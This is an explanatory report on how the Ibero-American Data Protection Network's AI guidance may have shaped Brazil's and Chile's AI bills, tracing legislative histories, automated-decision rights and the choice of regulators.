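# The Ibero-American Data Protection Network's influence on Latin American AI regulation

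## The network and its guidance on AI

The Ibero-American Data Protection Network (RIPD, from its Spanish name) is a forum of data protection authorities from the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries of Europe and the Americas. These public bodies supervise the use of personal data in their countries and can usually investigate and impose penalties. The network publishes model rules for national data protection laws and has issued guidance on artificial intelligence since 2019, but none of these texts is binding. During the same period, legislators in Brazil, Chile and other Latin American countries began to draft AI laws, and parts of their bills resemble the network's recommendations. Those parts also resemble European law, from which the network had borrowed, and this is the main reason it is hard to judge how much influence the network had.

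The network grew out of a June 2003 meeting of representatives from 14 countries in La Antigua, Guatemala. That November, the Ibero-American heads of state and government backed it in the final declaration of their summit in Santa Cruz de la Sierra, Bolivia. Any of the 22 countries in the Ibero-American community can take part. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, holds the permanent secretariat, and Brazil's, the ANPD, holds the presidency. Spain's role gives an authority that applies European Union law every day a permanent place at the centre of a mostly Latin American body.

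The network's members have powers in their own countries and sometimes use them together, as in their joint action on ChatGPT, but the network itself cannot order a company or a parliament to do anything. Its advice affects a statute only if someone brings it into the legislative process, such as an authority that comments on a bill, an adviser who has read the guidance, or a legislator who copies a clause.

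### The 2017 Standards and their European sources

The network adopted its first guidelines for harmonising the region's laws in 2007. In October 2016, the heads of state and government, meeting in Cartagena de Indias, asked for a proposal on cooperation in data protection. This led to a fuller model, RIPD's *Estándares de Protección de Datos Personales para los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2017), which the authorities approved in Santiago de Chile on 20 June 2017. The 2017 Standards were meant to give countries without a data protection law a starting point and to help countries with an old law modernise it. They cover the principles for handling personal data, people's rights over their data, transfers abroad and the independence of the supervising authority.

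RIPD's *Estándares de Protección de Datos de los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2026) lists the sources of the 2017 text it revises. They include the OECD's privacy guidelines, the privacy framework of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, Convention 108 (the Council of Europe's treaty on the automated processing of personal data), and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 (GDPR). A recital describes the EU's framework as "referente obligado y determinante", an obligatory and decisive reference, for national data protection laws in the region.

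Carrillo and Jackson (2022), in *Follow the Leader?*, and Veronese and colleagues (2023) both treat the network as a carrier of the European model into Latin America. That role gives it some influence, since a carrier can decide when a rule arrives and in what form. But the GDPR has official Spanish and Portuguese versions, so a legislator in Santiago or Brasília can read it without the network's help. Uruguay, Mexico and Argentina have also joined Convention 108 directly. Crediting the network with a European rule in a Latin American law therefore requires some reason to think the rule came through the network rather than by another route.

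The Standards mix mandatory and advisory language. According to one recital of the 2026 version, national laws "must" adopt the Standards' reference points. But the formula of adoption a few pages later describes the whole text as guidance, and the articles repeatedly leave exceptions and procedures to domestic law. The authorities plainly wanted to shape legislation, but the text doesn't show whether they succeeded.

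### The 2019 AI guidance

The network turned to AI on 21 June 2019, at its annual meeting in Naucalpan de Juárez, Mexico, where the members approved two documents. The shorter, the General Recommendations, is a list of ten pieces of advice. The longer, RIPD's *Orientaciones Específicas* (2019), or Specific Guidelines, fills in the detail and takes the 2017 Standards as the common reference for all members. The ten general recommendations are these:

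1. Comply with local rules on personal data.
2. Carry out privacy impact studies.
3. Build in privacy, ethics and security by design and by default.
4. Put the principle of demonstrated accountability into practice.
5. Set up suitable governance of personal data in organisations that develop AI products.
6. Adopt measures that secure the data protection principles in AI projects.
7. Respect people's rights over their data and give them effective ways to use those rights.
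8. Ensure the quality of personal data.
9. Use anonymisation tools.
10. Increase trust and transparency towards the people whose data are at stake.

Some of these ideas, such as the first and the tenth, are too general for anyone to tell from a bill whether its drafters followed them. Five others are specific enough to become legal duties.

An impact assessment is a study that an organisation carries out before using a system. It describes what the system will do with personal data, identifies how this could harm people's rights, and sets out measures to reduce the harm. For example, a hospital planning to use software to rank patients for surgery would have to ask whether the ranking might disadvantage patients with sparse medical records, and what it would do about that. The GDPR already required such studies for high-risk processing.

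Privacy by design addresses the same concern during development. The developer limits what data the system collects, who can see it and how long it is kept before the product is built. "By default" means that the protective setting applies unless the user changes it. The network's wording adds ethics and security to privacy, whereas the corresponding article of the GDPR covers only data protection.

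Accountability requires an organisation to be able to prove that it complies, using policies, records and audits, instead of waiting for a regulator to find a breach. Data quality matters because a system that learns from wrong, old or unrepresentative records will repeat their faults in later cases, so an error that once affected one file can affect thousands of people.

The last of the five deals with automated decisions, which software makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. The guidance here is based on the 2017 Standards, which closely followed the GDPR. Under them, a person has the right not to be subject to such a decision when it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and legal authorisation, with safeguards such as human intervention and a chance to contest the outcome.

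The authorities wrote the 2019 General Recommendations for organisations that develop AI, which limits how much of their content one can expect to find in legislation. Whereas the network's 2017 Standards gave parliaments something close to draft articles, a legislator who wanted to put the good practice in the Recommendations into law would still have had to turn it into duties, choose a regulator and set penalties.

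### What the 2026 texts add

The network returned to the subject in 2026 with two texts. The authorities unanimously approved the first, a revision of the 2017 Standards (the "2026 Standards"), in Cartagena de Indias on 26 May. The second (the "2026 AI Standards") deals only with AI. The AEPD announced it on 12 November in *La Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos aprueba unos Estándares internacionales pioneros* (2026) and reported that this vote was also unanimous.

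The Ibero-American General Secretariat (SEGIB), which supports the summits of heads of state and government, published a long preparatory study by the Colombian jurist Nelson Remolina Angarita, *Actualización de los estándares de protección de datos de la Red Iberoamericana*. The study proposes amendments on AI, neurotechnology, children and the design of authorities. European law came up again, in a section on the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 regulation of AI systems. The section covers the practices the Act prohibits, its assessment of effects on fundamental rights and its right to an explanation.

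Much of what is new in the 2026 Standards concerns inferred data, which is information that a system deduces about people who never supplied it. For example, a shop that infers from purchases that a customer is probably ill has created health data. Under the Standards, inferences, profiles and predictions need safeguards of quality, relevance, proportionality and supervision, and organisations must periodically check how reliable they are. However, the right to take one's data to another provider does not cover inferences.

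The AI Standards state that the public availability of data does not by itself authorise their use in training, the process by which a model learns from examples. This contradicts a common defence of web scraping. The 2026 Standards lift the ban on handling sensitive data that a person has manifestly made public, but the two provisions are compatible because all processing still needs a separate legal ground, such as consent or a legitimate interest. A developer who collected public posts about users' religion would still need such a ground.

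The May text sets further conditions on training. A company that wants to reuse old data to train or adjust a system must first examine whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Using AI does not by itself justify mass data collection. If a company relies on its legitimate interests to develop or run an AI system, people have an unconditional right to object. The drafters conceded that removing someone's data, or the inferences drawn from it, may not always be technically feasible.

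The European Commission had already included that unconditional right, for the same situation, in its November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the current GDPR, a company can defeat many objections by showing compelling grounds. The network's new definition of scientific research also follows the Commission's proposal almost phrase by phrase. So a provision that is absent from the current GDPR may still come from Europe rather than from the network.

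The AI Standards also contain specific guidance on generative AI, which produces content such as text and images; on agentic AI, which carries out chains of actions with little supervision; and on biometrics, emotion recognition and data about brain activity. People must be able to find out whether a system has used their data, challenge automated decisions and demand real human intervention in them. The AEPD, the network's own secretariat, calls the text the first international instrument to treat data protection in AI comprehensively in the form of articles. This form makes the text easier to copy into a law than the 2019 advice.

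The political standing of the May text is less clear than its content. El Derecho's *La Red Iberoamericana actualiza el marco común de privacidad* (2026) reported in June that the network would send the 2026 Standards to SEGIB for possible adoption at the Madrid summit of 4 and 5 November. Ministers meeting in Madrid on 3 November "validated" the network's data protection standards, according to the Spanish government's release of that date, *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026) described the standards as non-binding frameworks that respect each country's laws and priorities.

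It is unclear whether the heads of state and government then adopted the Standards. Adoption would have given the Standards more political weight but no legal force. The summit did produce a consensus declaration, which the previous one, in Cuenca, Ecuador, in 2024, had failed to do. Ruiz Devesa (2026), in *La cumbre del relanzamiento iberoamericano*, noted that neither Brazil nor Mexico attended at the highest level and that many of the agreed measures had yet to be carried out. The summit's main digital product was a voluntary alliance through which countries are to cooperate on data, language models and computing capacity. The AI Standards were not yet public during the summit, and the AEPD announced them a week after it ended.

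### A refused loan

A loan application illustrates the most consequential change of wording in 2026. A bank's software scores a woman's application and marks it for refusal. Company policy requires a person to sign off, so an employee approves the refusal without opening the file, along with forty other refusals that morning.

Suppose the country's law, like the GDPR, gives a right against decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The bank can argue that an employee took the final step, so the decision was not solely automated and the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply. On a literal reading, the bank wins. The applicant then loses her right to an explanation and to a review by someone who might think about her case, even though the employee only clicked without reading.

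The EU's data protection authorities stated in their guidelines on the GDPR that token human involvement does not exempt a decision from the rule on "solely" automated decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Latin American countries that copied the European wording did not adopt the European case law with it, so whether their rules cover a refusal that a person issues without reading depends on who interprets them.

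The 2026 Standards resolve this in Article 29, which covers decisions based "exclusiva o esencialmente" (exclusively or essentially) on automated processing. In this case, the software did all the assessing and the employee only clicked, so the refusal was essentially automated. El Derecho explains the change by noting that the human part is only apparent or residual in many current systems.

The bank could also invoke Article 29's exception for automated processing that is necessary for entering into a contract, such as a loan. Even then, the applicant can demand intervention by someone who understands the main grounds on which the system works, can assess its result critically and can give reasons for departing from it. She can also ask for the main criteria behind the refusal, give her side and contest the outcome. The bank would meet none of these requirements by sending her file back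 to the same employee to confirm the refusal again without reading it.

Hard cases remain because RIPD set no threshold for "essentially". If the employee opens each file, spends half a minute on it and overrules the software once in two hundred cases, it is hard to say whether they are exercising real judgment or just routinely approving the software's decisions. To decide, a regulator would need the bank's records of how long each review took, what the employee could see, how often anyone disagreed with the score and what happened to them when they did, all of which the new wording makes relevant.

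### How to recognise the network's influence

A bill in the region that requires impact assessments matches the network's 2019 advice, but it also matches the GDPR, the EU AI Act and the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO adopted in 2021. The OECD also issued AI principles in May 2019, a month before the Naucalpan meeting. Because a bill could have drawn on any of these sources, its similarity to the network's advice is weak evidence that the network influenced it.

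Three kinds of evidence are better. The plainest is a citation of the network in the bill, its explanatory text or the papers of the commission that drafted it. A citation proves that somebody had the network's document, but drafters may have added it to support a choice they had already made, so it is stronger evidence when attached to a particular clause. The second is wording in the bill that appears in the network's texts but not in European, OECD or UNESCO ones. The third is evidence that an official who worked on the network's guidance then took the idea into a national draft, or that an authority pressed for it in a formal opinion.

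Wording needs the most care as evidence of the network's influence. "Privacy, ethics and security by design" would be a fair marker because the European formula is narrower. "Responsabilidad demostrada" (demonstrated accountability) differs from the "responsabilidad proactiva" of the GDPR's Spanish version, but it would prove nothing in a Colombian bill because Colombia's own rules have used the phrase since 2013. The unconditional right to object does not work as a marker because of the Commission's proposal. "Exclusively or essentially" automated is probably the best marker, since European law keeps the word "solely" and reaches a similar result through interpretation.

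Any claim of influence must also fit the dates. The 2019 guidance preceded the region's main AI bills and could have shaped them. The 2026 texts came after most of those bills were drafted, so they could have influenced later amendments and new proposals, but not the original drafts. Where an older national rule matches a newer network provision, the network may have borrowed from the country. Chile, for example, added protection of brain activity to its constitution in 2021, five years before the network had an article on the subject.

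Saverino and colleagues (2026) note that there is little official evidence of the impact of the 2019 recommendations. Drafters often do not record what they read, and authorities may give advice by telephone. A missing citation therefore does not prove that the network had no effect on a bill, but anyone who claims an effect still needs evidence for it.

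## Brazil's AI bill and its data protection authority

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, is a good place to look for any influence the network has had on AI law. The bill would give people rights over decisions made with AI. It would also put the ANPD, the data protection authority that now presides over the network, in charge of coordinating AI regulation. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024. As of 5 December 2026, there was no report of a vote in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

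### From the jurists to the Chamber

The text began in 2022, when Rodrigo Pacheco, the Senate's president, appointed a commission of jurists to draft a replacement for several earlier AI bills. Miriam Wimmer, a director of the ANPD, was a member. The commission reported that December, and Pacheco filed its draft as a bill in May 2023.

A temporary Senate committee took over the bill in August 2023. Its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, was responsible for assessing amendments and redrafting the text. Senators fought over the bill heavily, and the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, lists amendments numbered up to 244. The committee approved Gomes's version on 5 December 2024. The full Senate passed it on 10 December, with four senators recorded against, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025.

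In the Chamber of Deputies, a special committee chaired by Luísa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, planned to hold hearings before writing its report (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025). Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a civil society group, counted 12 hearings between May and September 2025. The report took much longer. In early June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, wanted a committee vote by 9 June and a plenary vote by the end of the month (PB Agora, *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho*, 2026). On 9 June he postponed the vote because the text was still being written and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The agreement had practical value because any bill the Chamber amends goes back to the Senate, which can reject the changes. In July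 the vote was postponed again, until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026).

On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described the bill as still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it. In late November, after the elections, Prado's *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (2026) reported that Ribeiro favoured looser obligations for AI, and quoted a campaigner who accused the rapporteur of hollowing out the regulation. At the start of December the Chamber passed a separate technology bill, on competition in digital markets, which Motta celebrated in Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. The AI bill will not lapse when the legislature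 ends in January 2027, because the Chamber's rules exempt bills that come from the Senate, but the Senate's text may not be the one that becomes law.

### What the Senate's text requires

The bill sorts AI systems by risk. It bans those of "excessive risk", which include systems that manipulate people into harming themselves or others, social scoring by public authorities, tools that predict crime from a person's traits or past behaviour, and autonomous weapons. It also bans real-time biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition, with exceptions for police work. "High-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, medical diagnosis and the courts, are legal but subject to stricter requirements.

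A company cannot avoid the high-risk classification by having an employee supervise the system. One amendment would have exempted AI in the justice system whenever a human supervised it. Gomes rejected it in *Complementação de Voto*, the rapporteur's statement of late November 2024, arguing that operators may trust the output too much to question it.

People affected by a high-risk system would have three main rights:

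- to an explanation of the decision, recommendation or prediction;
- to contest it and ask for a review;
- to have a human carry out the review, taking account of the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

The list of rights is narrower than the one the jurists proposed. Gomes's November text removed the separate right to "human determination" and kept its substance only for high-risk systems. It also made all the rights depend on technical feasibility, with a duty to seek effective alternatives where compliance isn't feasible. A company could therefore respond to a request for human review by arguing that review is impossible at its scale, and the regulator would have to decide whether that is true.

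Developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) would have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems. But the November changes weakened the step before it, the preliminary assessment in which a company works out how risky its system is, by reducing it from a legal obligation to good practice. A company that skips this step may never realise that it has to do the full impact assessment. Fines could reach 50 million reais per infraction, or 2 per cent of a company's Brazilian revenue.

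The bill also goes well beyond data protection. It would make AI developers pay rights holders for the use of their works. Caldero (2026) singled out this part of the bill in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*. The network's 2019 AI guidance has no equivalent.

### The SIA and the executive's second bill

The bill creates the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA) to enforce its rules. Existing regulators, such as the Central Bank for finance and Anatel for telecommunications, would supervise AI in their own sectors. One authority would coordinate them and regulate the sectors that have no regulator.

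Gomes's draft of April 2024 left the choice of coordinating authority to the executive. In May the ANPD sent the committee its proposed amendments, *PL 2338* (2024), in which it described itself as the most suitable body to lead. It also asked that the coordinator be defined as a body that is not subordinate to a ministry and whose directors serve fixed terms, because the coordinator would have to regulate the government too. DataGuidance's *Brazil* reported that a consolidated draft of 18 June designated the ANPD. The sequence suggests that the ANPD's lobbying worked, though Gomes might have chosen it anyway.

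The ANPD's appointment has a constitutional flaw. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president may propose a law that creates federal bodies or gives them new duties. PL 2338 came from a senator, and the Supreme Court has held that a president's signature does not fix this kind of flaw. A company fined by the ANPD could argue that Congress never validly gave it the power to do so. In 2018, the same problem led President Michel Temer to veto the articles of the general data protection law (LGPD) that created the ANPD. He then created it by a provisional measure, a decree with immediate force that Congress must later confirm.

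In December 2025, the executive sent Congress its own bill, PL 6237/2025, to create the SIA. Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) described it as a complement to the Senate's text. Both versions make the ANPD a central regulator and leave sector regulators in charge of their fields. The executive's version adds a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence, through which the government would set policy direction. The ANPD would gain a firmer legal basis but would have to share control of the system with ministries.

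### Testing for the network's influence

Neither the ANPD's proposals on definitions and people's rights nor Senator Gomes's list of the main changes of November 2024 mentions the network. The ANPD justifies its wording by citing the OECD's definition of AI, the EU AI Act, Brazil's law on startups and the LGPD. Gomes refers to the G20 leaders' declaration, a United Nations committee and Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, and he presents the new text as a move away from Europe's precautionary approach. The ANPD's omission is more significant than the senator's because the ANPD belonged to the network and had good reason to cite its AI guidance if it thought this would help persuade senators.

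The remaining places where a citation could matter are the jurists' report, which is more than 900 pages long, and the record of the Chamber's hearings.

The wording of one ANPD proposal is closer to the EU AI Act than to the network's guidance. The ANPD wanted to restore a clause from the 2023 bill requiring human supervisors of a high-risk system to be able to understand its capacities and limits, be aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its results correctly, decide not to use it or override it, and intervene or stop it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists the same five abilities in the same order, and they were already in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, before the jurists met. The ANPD pointed out the similarity. The network's guidance has no such list.

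Other provisions are harder to place:

| Provision | The network's 2019 AI guidance | The Senate's text | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Transparency towards the people whose data are at stake | A right to an explanation of a high-risk system's decision, recommendation or prediction | A right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
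| Human review | Human intervention as a safeguard for automated decisions, following the 2017 Standards | A right to human review for high-risk systems, within technical limits | A duty to design and run high-risk systems under human oversight, but no general right to a review |
| Impact assessment | A privacy impact study | An algorithmic impact assessment by developers or deployers of high-risk systems | A fundamental rights assessment by public bodies and some private deployers |

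For the first and third rows, the dates rule out simple copying from the EU AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained neither a right to an explanation nor a fundamental rights assessment. The European Parliament added both to its position in June 2023, a month after Pacheco filed the bill. The network had recommended impact studies and transparency four years earlier, but Brazil's own LGPD, which took much of its structure from the GDPR, already provided for impact reports and for information about the criteria behind automated decisions. The jurists, several of whom had helped shape the LGPD, therefore did not need to learn of either from the network.

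The bill does not follow the network's distinctive language. The 2023 text called for privacy by design and by default, the European formula, and left out the ethics and security that the network had added. The Senate's text also contains nothing like "exclusively or essentially" automated. It achieves a similar result by attaching the rights to high-risk systems and covering recommendations as well as decisions, so it matters much less whether an employee formally approved the outcome. The Senate voted for this seventeen months before the network approved its own solution.

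The network may have influenced Brazil's bill through Wimmer's seat on the commission or through the ANPD's submissions. However, the ANPD began work only in November 2020 and had no part in the network's 2019 guidance. The ANPD's influence on the bill can be shown, but there is no comparable evidence that it was passing on the network's advice.

### How Brazil lost its human reviewer

Article 20 of the LGPD is a test case for the influence of the network's older text, the 2017 Standards. The version Congress passed in August 2018 gave people the right to request a review "by a natural person" of decisions that affect their interests and are based solely on automated processing. It expressly covered decisions that define someone's credit or consumer profile.

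The requirement for human review lasted less than five months. The provisional measure of December 2018 that created the ANPD deleted the words "by a natural person". When Congress converted the measure into law, it tried to restore the requirement in a softer form, which the ANPD could adjust to a company's size and the volume of its data. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph on 8 July 2019, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of startups, and would hurt credit analysis. Congress failed to override the veto.

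People still have a right to a review, but the company can choose how to carry it out. If a bank's software refuses a loan, the bank can run the application through a second program and report that the review confirmed the refusal, without any employee considering the case. The applicant can still ask for the criteria and procedures behind the decision. If the bank withholds them as trade secrets, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination.

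The 2017 Standards had already recommended human intervention, and the network's members approved their AI guidance in Naucalpan seventeen days before the veto. Neither text prevented it, nor did the GDPR, which also requires human intervention and has far more prestige. The episode shows how little a model law can do once a government has decided that a safeguard is too burdensome. Brazil also had no working data protection authority in 2019, so no public body had the task of defending the clause.

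By 2024, the ANPD was asking the Senate to replace a vague right to human "supervision" with a right to human "intervention or review". The Senate's text includes a right to human review, but only for high-risk systems and subject to the feasibility caveat. In June 2026, the Chamber's science and technology committee also approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers, separate from PL 2338, that includes human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The ANPD does not deserve all the credit for these changes, because the government had also changed and the public had become more familiar with AI.

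### Should a data protection authority lead?

The ANPD argues that it is suited to regulating AI because it already enforces data protection across every sector, public and private. In July 2024 it used its existing powers to order Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of non-compliance. It objected to the legal ground Meta relied on, the obstacles for people who wanted to opt out and the use of children's data. Meta complied, and the ANPD lifted the ban at the end of August after the company agreed to notify users, simplify the opt-out and exclude minors' data.

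The case supports the ANPD's claim to competence, since it acted within days of Meta's new policy taking effect and won changes. It also shows the limits of that claim, because the ANPD needed no AI law to act and the case concerned only personal data. A faulty system that controls a power grid may harm thousands of people without processing any personal data, and experience with privacy complaints is little help there. The network's 2026 AI Standards, under which public availability does not by itself authorise training, came two years after the ANPD confronted Meta over training on public posts. If either borrowed from the other on this point, the network may well have borrowed from Brazil.

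The usual answer to the objection about expertise is the SIA's design, under which the Central Bank would judge credit models, the health regulator would judge diagnostic tools, and the ANPD would coordinate. In November 2024, Gomes went further by giving sector regulators a larger role in impact assessments and the reporting of serious incidents. This answers the objection but somewhat weakens the ANPD's own argument for a strong centre. If the ANPD cannot overrule the Central Bank, its guidance may end up applying only outside the Central Bank's remit.

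The lack of resources is harder to solve. The ANPD is young and small compared with the regulators it would coordinate, and Congress has since made it responsible for enforcing a 2025 law protecting children online. In response, the government turned the authority into a full regulatory agency in September 2025 and provided for 200 specialist posts. This is a real improvement, but the new staff must also help enforce the children's law, and the AI bill would add the supervision of high-risk AI across the economy.

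Industry mostly objects to the bill's cost and legal uncertainty. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, accepted that Brazil needs clear rules but wanted them to promote innovation. Jornal Empresas e Negócios published a stronger warning, that a law meant to bring predictability could do the reverse. Some of these objections are to the bill as a whole and would apply whoever enforced it. Industry's specific fear about the ANPD is that a body whose mission is to protect a right will treat every use of data as a threat. The Meta case is some evidence against this, since the ANPD let the training go ahead once the company had changed its terms. A company that trains on personal data will also answer to the ANPD under the LGPD whichever body leads on AI, so a different lead regulator would give it a second authority to satisfy over the same system.

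The network's 2019 guidance did not recommend which body should lead, so Brazil was not following it by choosing the ANPD. Chile's bill also relies on a data protection agency, but the country had not yet set one up when its government proposed the law.

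## Chile's AI bill and its new data protection agency

When Chile's government proposed an AI law in May 2024, it gave enforcement to a Personal Data Protection Agency that Congress had not yet created. Congress created the agency that December in Law 21.719, but in late November 2026 it still had no governing council. A new government has asked the Senate to replace the AI bill. The original bill resembles Brazil's in many ways, although Chile had no authority like the ANPD to bring the network's advice into the drafting.

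### From the deputies' motion to the substitute

The first proposal was *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (Lagomarsino and other deputies, 2023), motion 15869-19 of April 2023. It would have required every developer, supplier and user to get permission from a National AI Commission, housed in the Science Ministry, before developing, selling or using an AI system. Read literally, this requirement would have applied even to a student using a chatbot. The commission would have had 60 days to answer, and each permit would have lasted five years.

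President Gabriel Boric's government sent its own bill, 16821-19, to the Chamber of Deputies on 7 May 2024. The Chamber merged it with the motion, and the government's text became the basis for debate. *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025) reports that the Chamber's committee heard more than 35 organisations and experts, and that the government amended its own bill five times. By December 2025 the Chamber had approved the bill, reduced from 32 permanent articles to 18, and sent it to the Senate.

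José Antonio Kast's government, which took office in March 2026, wanted a different law. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported in August that the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, considered Boric's bill incoherent and too close to European law, with its emphasis on risks and prohibitions. Lincolao looked instead to the United States and Singapore. In *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*, experts interviewed by Corvalán (2026) warned that it would be hard to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

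The president's advisers, the finance ministry and the ministry that manages relations with Congress then raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to the minister's draft, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). One objection concerned the cost of a tax break for technology companies. The Senate's Future Challenges committee waited for the draft. When it did not arrive, the committee unanimously approved the existing bill in general terms in early November. The vote sent the bill to the Senate floor, with a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley*.

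The government filed its substitute on the day of the deadline. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes the substitute as a framework law that allows people to develop and use AI without prior authorisation, focuses strongly on the state and leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws. Boric's 2024 bill did not require prior authorisation either; only the deputies' motion did. Leaving penalties to other laws is a bigger change, because that bill had its own fines and enforcer.

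### What the 2024 bill would require

The bill divides uses of AI into four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The bill bans these uses, which include subliminal manipulation that causes harm, discriminatory social scoring, building facial recognition databases from images scraped off the internet, and inferring emotions at work or in schools. It also bans real-time biometric identification in public places, with an exception for police and prosecutors.
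- **High risk.** These uses could significantly harm people's health, safety or rights. They are legal if the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and security.
- **Limited risk.** These systems, such as a customer service chatbot, might mislead the people who interact with them, who should therefore be told that they are dealing with a machine.
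- **No evident risk.** This level covers everything else.

The bill defines high risk only in general terms. A ministerial regulation would list the specific uses, based on a proposal from a new Technical Advisory Council on AI. The science minister would chair the council. Its other members, all unpaid, would be eight officials, three academics, two industry representatives and two people from civil society. The council would revise its proposed list at least every two years, so that the list could keep up with the technology without a new law. The Chamber removed the council from the bill, so people outside government are no longer guaranteed a say in which uses count as high risk.

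Public bodies could also set up test spaces, known elsewhere as regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new systems for a limited time before marketing them. For example, a health authority and a start-up could agree on a plan for testing diagnostic software. If the start-up followed the plan in good faith, it would not face administrative fines for breaking the AI law. It would still have to compensate any patient the software harmed, and the authority could stop the test if the start-up failed to reduce a serious risk.

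The Personal Data Protection Agency would enforce all this. It could demand information from companies, summon witnesses, handle complaints and impose fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units, about US$1.4 million in December 2026. The government justified this choice in a single sentence of the bill's opening statement, Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), saying that every AI system runs on data. This argument is weak because much of the data AI uses is not personal. The agency did have one practical advantage, since Congress was already creating it.

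### Law 21.719 and the agency's delayed start

Law 21.719 rewrites Chile's 1999 data protection law, which had no specialised authority to enforce it. The new law makes the agency an autonomous body that can issue binding general rules, investigate companies and public bodies, decide complaints and impose fines. The basic fines are capped at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 monthly tax units, the same three ceilings as in the AI bill. The agency can also propose legislation to the president and Congress and give Congress technical advice.

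The new article 8 bis gives people the right to object to, and not be subject to, decisions that are based on automated processing of their data and have legal effects or affect them significantly. The exceptions are for contracts, express consent and cases set out in law. Even when an exception applies, the organisation must provide for an explanation, human intervention, a chance for the person to give their view and a review of the decision.

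The article leaves out the word "solely", which in the GDPR limits the equivalent right to fully automated decisions. In the case of the refused loan, a Chilean bank would have to argue that the refusal was not "based on" automated processing at all. That is much harder than pointing to the employee's click, because the software did all the assessing. But the wording may cover too much. A doctor who considers a risk score along with an examination and a long conversation also bases a decision partly on automated processing, and the agency will have to decide whether the article applies.

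The law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. In October, the Senate's constitution committee approved in general terms a bill to postpone it by a year. According to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), companies and public bodies needed more time to adapt, and the agency needed time to issue rules. The bill would also enlarge the agency's council from three members to five, whom the president appoints with the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. By late October, the proposed date had moved from December 2027 to October 2027, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027*.

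Congress chose 15 October 2027 as the new date for the data protection law to take effect, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen*. El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Datos Personales* (2026) reported on 19 November that, after the Chamber's vote, the delay was ready to become law. The government still had to promulgate and publish it before 1 December to stop the data protection law from taking effect on the original date. The approved text also provides for the early appointment of the council, so that the agency can explain how it will apply the law before companies have to comply. An opinion column published on 21 November, El Mostrador's *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), still listed appointing the council and setting up the agency among the tasks ahead.

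### Where the wording came from

The president's message cites many sources but doesn't mention the network. The sources include UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system, the EU AI Act, voluntary commitments by American companies, Chinese rules on algorithms and a paper by a United Nations working group. The message also describes Chile's own AI policy and the work of committees in both houses of Congress. The network's absence from such a broad survey suggests that the drafters were not thinking much about its 2019 AI guidance. The deputies' motion doesn't mention the network either. It takes the EU's regulation as its base, though it wrongly describes the 2021 proposal as already adopted.

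One phrase in the government's bill resembles a 2019 recommendation by the network, but it also appears in the position on the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. The bill requires developers to design high-risk systems following "seguridad desde el diseño y por defecto" (security by design and by default). This clause closely follows the Parliament's sentence, including a reference to the "specific market segment" that has no obvious purpose in a Chilean law. Six of the bill's eight general principles also match a list in the Parliament's position, in the same order.

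EU negotiators later dropped the security phrase and the list of principles from the Act's articles, so the Chilean drafters almost certainly worked from the Parliament's version or from a text based on it. Without this evidence, the network's wording would have been a plausible source for the security clause, since it came four years before the Parliament's.

The 2017 Standards could have influenced Law 21.719 more directly, since they were meant as a model for this kind of law. But the timing weakens the case, because President Michelle Bachelet's government sent the bill to Congress in March 2017, three months before the network approved the Standards. Some borrowing is still possible, since the bill's drafters could have seen an early version and Congress then spent more than seven years amending the bill.

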